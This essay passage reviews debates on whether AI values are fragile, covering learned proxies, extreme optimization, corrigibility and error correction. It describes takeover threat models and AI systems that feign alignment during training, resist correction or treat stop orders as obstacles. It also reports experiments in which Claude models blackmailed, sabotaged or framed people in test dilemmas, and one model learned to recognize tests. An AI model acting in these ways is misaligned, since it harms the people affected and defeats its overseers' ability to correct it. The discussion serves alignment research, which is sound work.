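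The rate at which staff decisions lead to disaster is sometimes easy to bound. If a company has records of a million past decisions by its staff, none of which led to a disaster, it can be about 95 percent confident that the underlying rate is below three in a million. If it will accept one chance in 10,000 of a disaster per decision, it can set *q* to 0.03 and let the system choose from the top 3 percent of what its staff would do. But this limit applies to each decision, so a system that made a hundred decisions a day at the accepted level of risk would cause a disaster about once every hundred days.

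## Do values learned from data escape the two claims?

Limiting how hard an agent optimizes makes a poor proxy less dangerous, but developers can also try to get a better proxy. They now usually do this with machine learning, training a neural network on many examples instead of writing down what people value. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom, the robot that ignores beauty and Armstrong's forgotten component all involve a formula with something left out. If learning from data produces milder errors, as Grace expected in her 2019 essay, value fragility might hold for formulas but not for the AI systems that people build.

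### Faces without noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, draws an analogy with human faces. Faces seem fragile because one without a nose looks badly wrong, but a neural network trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. Grace shows eight computer-generated portraits, not picked for quality, and none lacks a feature. She once saw a generated person whose face was neon green goo, but she guesses that developers who cared could make this very rare. She thinks people leave out boredom when they list human values because they, like the children, are working from memory. Writing values down probably seemed closer to the plan in 2009, when Yudkowsky published his essay.

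This argument concerns the measure on errors, since deletions could be rare among learned errors even if every deletion were disastrous. Grace argues that *d*, the distance between an AI's values and the human values it learned from, need not be zero. People's values would probably still differ after long reflection, so human values cover a region, and a future run by an AI inside that region would be no worse on average than one run by other people. She expects *d* to shrink with more data. If people also learn their values largely from examples, machines' errors might be about as large as the differences between people.

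Grace cannot think of a value function close enough to human values for training to produce it that would still be an absolute disaster. She asks whether the disaster is supposed to come from valuing satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy. The earlier examples suggest that this kind of mistake usually does little harm. Another of her candidates is more worrying. An AI might notice how often people do nothing, conclude that they want everything to stay as it is, and crush attempts to improve the world. Marklund and colleagues' three-state example is similar, because a standard method of learning from people's choices treats means as ends, and unlimited data do not correct the error. The face generator is good evidence that training avoids careless omissions, but weaker evidence about mistakes caused by the learning method.

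Faces are also an unusually easy case. Ronny Fernandez, who discussed Grace's arguments with her, pointed out that people recognize human faces perfectly but do not perfectly recognize worlds that are good by human standards. Some plans look wonderful to people but are awful, and a network that copied human judgments exactly would copy those mistakes too. Human behavior is also ambiguous. A commenter on the 2019 essay, drawing on AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's work, noted that inferring values from behavior requires an assumption about which behavior is irrational, and that this assumption may leave out something important.

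### What counts as similar

Wentworth objected to the 2019 essay that nobody knows the right way to measure the distance between a description of human values and the truth. Shah answered that machine learning is good at learning such distances. Moving a photograph of a cat sideways by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel but leaves the cat the same, so a simple rule that compares images pixel by pixel is a poor guide to what they show. Shah agreed that mathematically simple rules for vision or speech would be very fragile, but trained networks do these tasks well.

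The obvious difficulty is adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. Shah thought they exist because image datasets are not rich enough, so networks learn concepts that predict the labels but are not the ones people care about. He expected a network to learn to understand the physical world much as people do, with roughly the human concept of a tree, if it had richer training. This would include images from many more conditions, data from touch and perhaps sound, and the ability to act and see what happened.

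Wentworth replied that this was exactly the problem, because a network needs to treat two things as similar whenever people do, and it can predict very well without doing so. He agreed that a network with richer data would probably have a humanlike concept of a tree, but he did not expect the same for values. He also did not think anyone could tell whether a network had learned the right notion of similarity, since nobody can state that notion even in human terms.

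The exchange ended when they found that Shah was predicting what would happen, while Wentworth wanted something people could verify. Wentworth compared the situation to building the largest bridge ever. Even if millions of smaller bridges of the same design had stood up, a safety engineer would still insist on a simulation, because a bridge of record size may behave differently. Another commenter objected that if the future goes well, it does not matter whether anyone verified it beforehand. Both positions are reasonable, because the lack of a proof is not evidence that learned values are bad, but it is a good reason not to give an AI irreversible power.

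Shah thought that freezing a learned representation of values and then making the agent much more capable was reasonably likely to turn out badly, though he was not sure. He expected real agents to keep learning. He also preferred systems that try to help people over systems that guess what people value and then optimize it. His example was a personal assistant, who can help an employer without knowing all of the employer's values.

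Wentworth's essay *Why Agent Foundations?* explains why he doesn't trust an AI just because it seems good early on. Suppose people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to pursue the good ones. People will label some bad outcomes as good, and the AI may learn a goal that matches the labels only in situations like those it trained on. Both flaws are nearly invisible at first and become serious only under strong optimization. Food made to photograph well looks spectacular and tastes mediocre, and a powerful AI that optimized for human approval might build a world that only looks good.

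But Wentworth argues that some proxies need not fail in this way. His example is an electronic device that leaks a radio signal. If the secret inside is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks its square, the correlation between the secret and the leak is zero, so an engineer who checks only for correlation will approve the device. An eavesdropper who picks up a 0, however, knows the secret is 0. If the engineer instead requires zero mutual information, which measures everything one signal reveals about another, no eavesdropper, however clever, can learn anything about the secret from the leak. Wentworth wants a definition of human values, or of helpfulness, that would hold up under optimization in the same way. He admits that finding such definitions is a rare skill.

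### Maximizing a learned concept

Nate Soares answered Grace's argument about faces by asking people to wake him when "the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". A face generator produces typical faces because it samples from a distribution learned from photographs. Soares had a different test in mind, which is to search for the image that scores highest on a network that judges whether an image shows a face.

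The two tests can give very different results. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has about 10^24,082 possible versions. Suppose that only one in 10^1,000 of them wrongly gets a higher score from the network than any real face. Nobody would ever pick such an image at random, but about 10^23,082 of them exist, and a search that keeps changing pixels to raise the score may well find one.

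Early experiments on image networks turned out much as Soares would expect. When researchers adjusted an image to maximize the response of particular neurons, they got pictures full of noise and meaningless fine patterns. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes a related point about adversarial examples, that people may think they have trained a network to recognize birds when it has learned a "squiggly alien set" of images that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds. In Kwa and colleagues' search, the string that the Starling reward model rated highest was likewise one that Llama would almost never write.

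Other ways of asking for an extreme example give more familiar results. A commenter on Grace's 2022 list found that the most probable setting of a face generator's random inputs yields a normal human face. Carlsmith reports in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that current systems respond reasonably when asked for the most cat-like image possible. But he leans toward direct search as the better test, because a system may not know what would maximize its own score, just as people may not know which food would taste best to them.

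Defenders of the analogy reply that nobody uses a face network the way Soares describes. Critics answer that someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, which may not resemble the most probable essay. An AI that is supposed to do better than people cannot just imitate them. Systems that plan by gradually turning random noise into a plan can combine imitation with seeking a high score. According to one participant in the debate, giving more weight to the score in these systems produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. Reducing *q* in a quantilizer has a similar tradeoff.

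Another objection is that an agent can act on its values without maximizing its own concepts. Someone looking for a partner wants a good relationship, not whatever most strongly activates their mental category of "good relationship". An AI might likewise pursue what it cares about without searching for the inputs its internal judge rates highest. This is possible, but it depends on how the AI chooses its plans. If it generates thousands of plans and carries out the one its judge rates highest, it performs a weaker version of Soares's test every time it acts.

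People might fail the test too. One commenter expected an image that maximally excited a person's face-detecting circuits to look eerie as well. If so, strange maxima are not unique to machines, and the test is a better argument against taking any learned concept to its extreme than against the concepts machines learn.

### From near misses to alien drives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on near misses than Yudkowsky did in 2009. Carlsmith quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky says current technology is too crude to produce an AI that has nearly all human values and lacks one or two. He thinks it is more likely that some terms of the AI's value function come out "sorta right on the training distribution" but have a maximum elsewhere that is far from what developers hoped. This brings his argument closer to extremal Goodhart.

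Carlsmith summarizes the book's main argument in three steps:

1. Training by anything like current methods gives an AI a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behavior.
2. The world that an AI with these drives wants most is worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI would be able to take over and create that world.

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to evolution. Natural selection favored people who had many descendants, but people evolved a taste for sex and sweet food instead of a desire for descendants. The difference became obvious when people invented condoms and ice cream. On this view, the good behavior of today's AI systems is like the large families of early humans, and new technology will reveal the systems' actual goals.

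Carlsmith has doubts about the first step. Evolution could not have made early humans care about reproductive fitness directly, because they had no such concept. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before developers train their behavior, so they probably already have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness that training can build on. He adds that even fairly basic training has produced good behavior in situations somewhat unlike the training examples. But he thinks it quite plausible that AI systems will have strange motives, so he also considers whether strange motives would be fatal.

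### Rejecting dangerous actions

Carlsmith accepts that optimizing the long-term future extremely hard for a goal that is not exactly right would create a roughly worthless world. He concludes that current methods are not fit to produce what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, an AI with values so good that people could safely let it optimize the universe without ever correcting it. But he does not think developers should try to build a sovereign. He thinks they need corrigible AI systems, which follow instructions without seizing power or resisting correction.

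A corrigible AI can rely on rules about actions instead of a ranking of possible futures. A person with a strict rule against lying will refuse to lie now, even if refusing means they will tell five lies later, because they are not trying to minimize the number of lies in the world. Carlsmith compares applying such a rule to sorting photographs. A network needs a less exact concept of a cat to recognize cats in unfamiliar photographs than to design the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, yet people use them successfully on photographs unlike those in the training data.

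He illustrates the difference with an AI that cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If honesty would have kept the AI safe, schmonesty will too, as long as the two also agree in the dangerous situations that arise. Two people who apply the word "honest" differently in far-fetched cases can still both be trustworthy. Even if an AI always took the most schmonest action available, there is no particular reason to expect that action to be a takeover. A goal about the long-term future is different, because power is useful for almost any such goal.

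Carlsmith notes that nobody has given a good argument for what he calls the "fragility of corrigibility", the claim that if one set of decision rules keeps an advanced AI safe, a slightly different set that leads to identical behavior in training would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. This is another counting claim, but the errors are in rules for rejecting actions. It also concerns something narrower than strange behavior, since most strange behavior is not an attempt to seize power.

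A rule can fail if the AI following it is also optimizing something else. Suppose a trading firm's AI considers 10,000 plans, 100 of which involve fraud, and every fraudulent plan earns more than any honest one. A filter has a 99 percent chance of catching each fraudulent plan, independently of the others. If the AI chose at random among the plans that pass, the chance of fraud would be about one in 10,000. But if it chooses the most profitable plan that passes, it commits fraud whenever the filter misses at least one fraudulent plan, which happens 63 percent of the time. Sorting plans is therefore easier than designing an ideal one only if nothing is selecting for the filter's mistakes.

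Carlsmith calls this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor" and considers it one of the two biggest obstacles to corrigibility. The other is how much weight to give a rule. If the weight is too low, the AI will break the rule when the stakes are high, but if it is too high, the AI may become so obsessed with avoiding any risk of a violation that it stops being useful. He points out that both problems would exist even if the AI's rules were perfectly human. He hopes that developers can reduce the danger by limiting the AI's options. He also suggests that an AI might pursue long-term goals only because its instructions tell it to. If its grasp of the instructions failed in a new situation, its pursuit of the goals might fail too, making it less useful but not necessarily dangerous.

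A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that training would produce an AI like this. Developers reward success at hard tasks, so the commenter expected the main planning process to aim at outcomes, with the rules as an outer shell. An AI that aims to finish a task may treat an order to stop as an obstacle.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply, in a passage Carlsmith quotes from the book's online supplement, that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, simply because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable. He thinks developers could increase an AI's abilities only where it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at that level, and keep training it on the work it actually does. He is most optimistic about AI systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. He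 thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strangely motivated superintelligent systems to refuse power, and that people should use the intermediate systems to find an alternative.

### Correcting errors along the way

In her 2019 essay, Grace questioned the assumption that an AI would keep its first set of values forever. If AI systems gradually become a large part of the world while people can still modify and replace them, the outcome depends on how strongly errors in their values push the world off course and how quickly people can correct them. She noted that the world is already full of companies, political processes and individuals whose aims differ from everyone else's, and that laws and social pressure restrain most of them.

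This argument depends on whether people keep their ability to correct AI systems' errors, which can determine whether the same small error is harmless or ruinous. In a simple model, AI systems move the world one unit further from what people want each year, and people then correct a fraction *r* of the total gap. If *r* stays constant, the gap just before each correction settles at 1/*r* units, which is 2 if people correct half of it each year and 10 if they correct a tenth. But if *r* falls toward zero as the AI systems gain influence, the gap grows without limit.

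The AI researcher Steven Byrnes added that corrigibility could protect this ability even if one AI became powerful very quickly. An AI that understood and respected people's desire for control would presumably ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so people could still change course later. Turner argued that if people keep steering the future through the AI, humans are still the goal system that shapes it, so Yudkowsky's condition in *Value is Fragile* may be met even though the AI's own values are imperfect.

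The strongest objection involves deception. In the discussion of Grace's essay, one commenter accepted her argument for an AI that openly pursues a slightly wrong proxy, but not for one that hides its aims to get through training. Once an AI starts pretending, training no longer keeps its real values close to the intended ones, so they could be completely different. The AI might also interfere with later corrections. Another AI might begin to deceive only after developers release it. Grace made the same exception in 2022, when she wrote that *d* could be almost any size if training produced a system that only pretended to share human values.

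Correction can also end without deception, for instance if one actor becomes more powerful than most others combined. Another commenter worried that advanced AI might be the last good chance to improve on human values, since any errors left afterward might become permanent. On this view, a future could be better than the present and still lose most of what was possible.

### How trained values generalize

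Experiments on language models now provide some direct evidence about what happens to trained values outside the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), working at Anthropic, tested the company's AI model Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests. The researchers then trained versions of it on different data and ran the tests again.

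| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid the bad action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of answers, more of them | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

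The last row gives the most support to the view that learned values generalize. In the training data, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model itself must act. Yet this training worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best results on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior, where training on dilemmas similar to the tests helped much less. The result depended on the quality of the answers. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehavior rose to 19 percent.

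In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. They suspect that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model relies on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

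Other results are less encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial dilemmas similar to the tests, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing training examples with a preference model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. This worked even worse than the simple filter that cut misbehavior from 22 to 15 percent, probably because the preference model, a learned proxy for human judgment, was unreliable outside the range of its own training examples.

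In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave them identical training in good behavior. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents. Examples of good behavior alone therefore did not determine how a model would generalize.

These experiments mainly sample one kind of error, in which a model takes a bad action that a researcher or another AI thought of in advance and put in a scenario. The results are averages over those scenarios, and a low average error does not limit the worst-case error. The tests can also miss errors that a model makes only when it believes the situation is real. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but had become much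 better at recognizing when it was being tested.

Carlsmith thinks that if an AI's misconduct in a new situation is evidence that alignment is hard, its good conduct in a new situation must be evidence that alignment is easier. He adds that misbehaving models have so far mostly pursued goals that people can understand, such as finishing a task or staying in operation, and not strange goals of their own. A commenter replied that an AI that cared only about reward would also behave well for as long as it could not escape control. How strong the evidence from good behavior is therefore depends on whether a badly motivated AI would have behaved differently in the same tests. A badly motivated AI that cannot tell a test from reality often would, but good behavior is much weaker evidence when the AI can tell the difference.

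In these experiments, the models chose among a few actions inside a story, such as sending a threatening email or not sending it. None of the experiments measures what a model's values would lead to under extreme optimization. The results therefore bear more directly on Carlsmith's question of whether an AI will reject dangerous actions than on Soares's question of what its learned concepts look like at their maximum.
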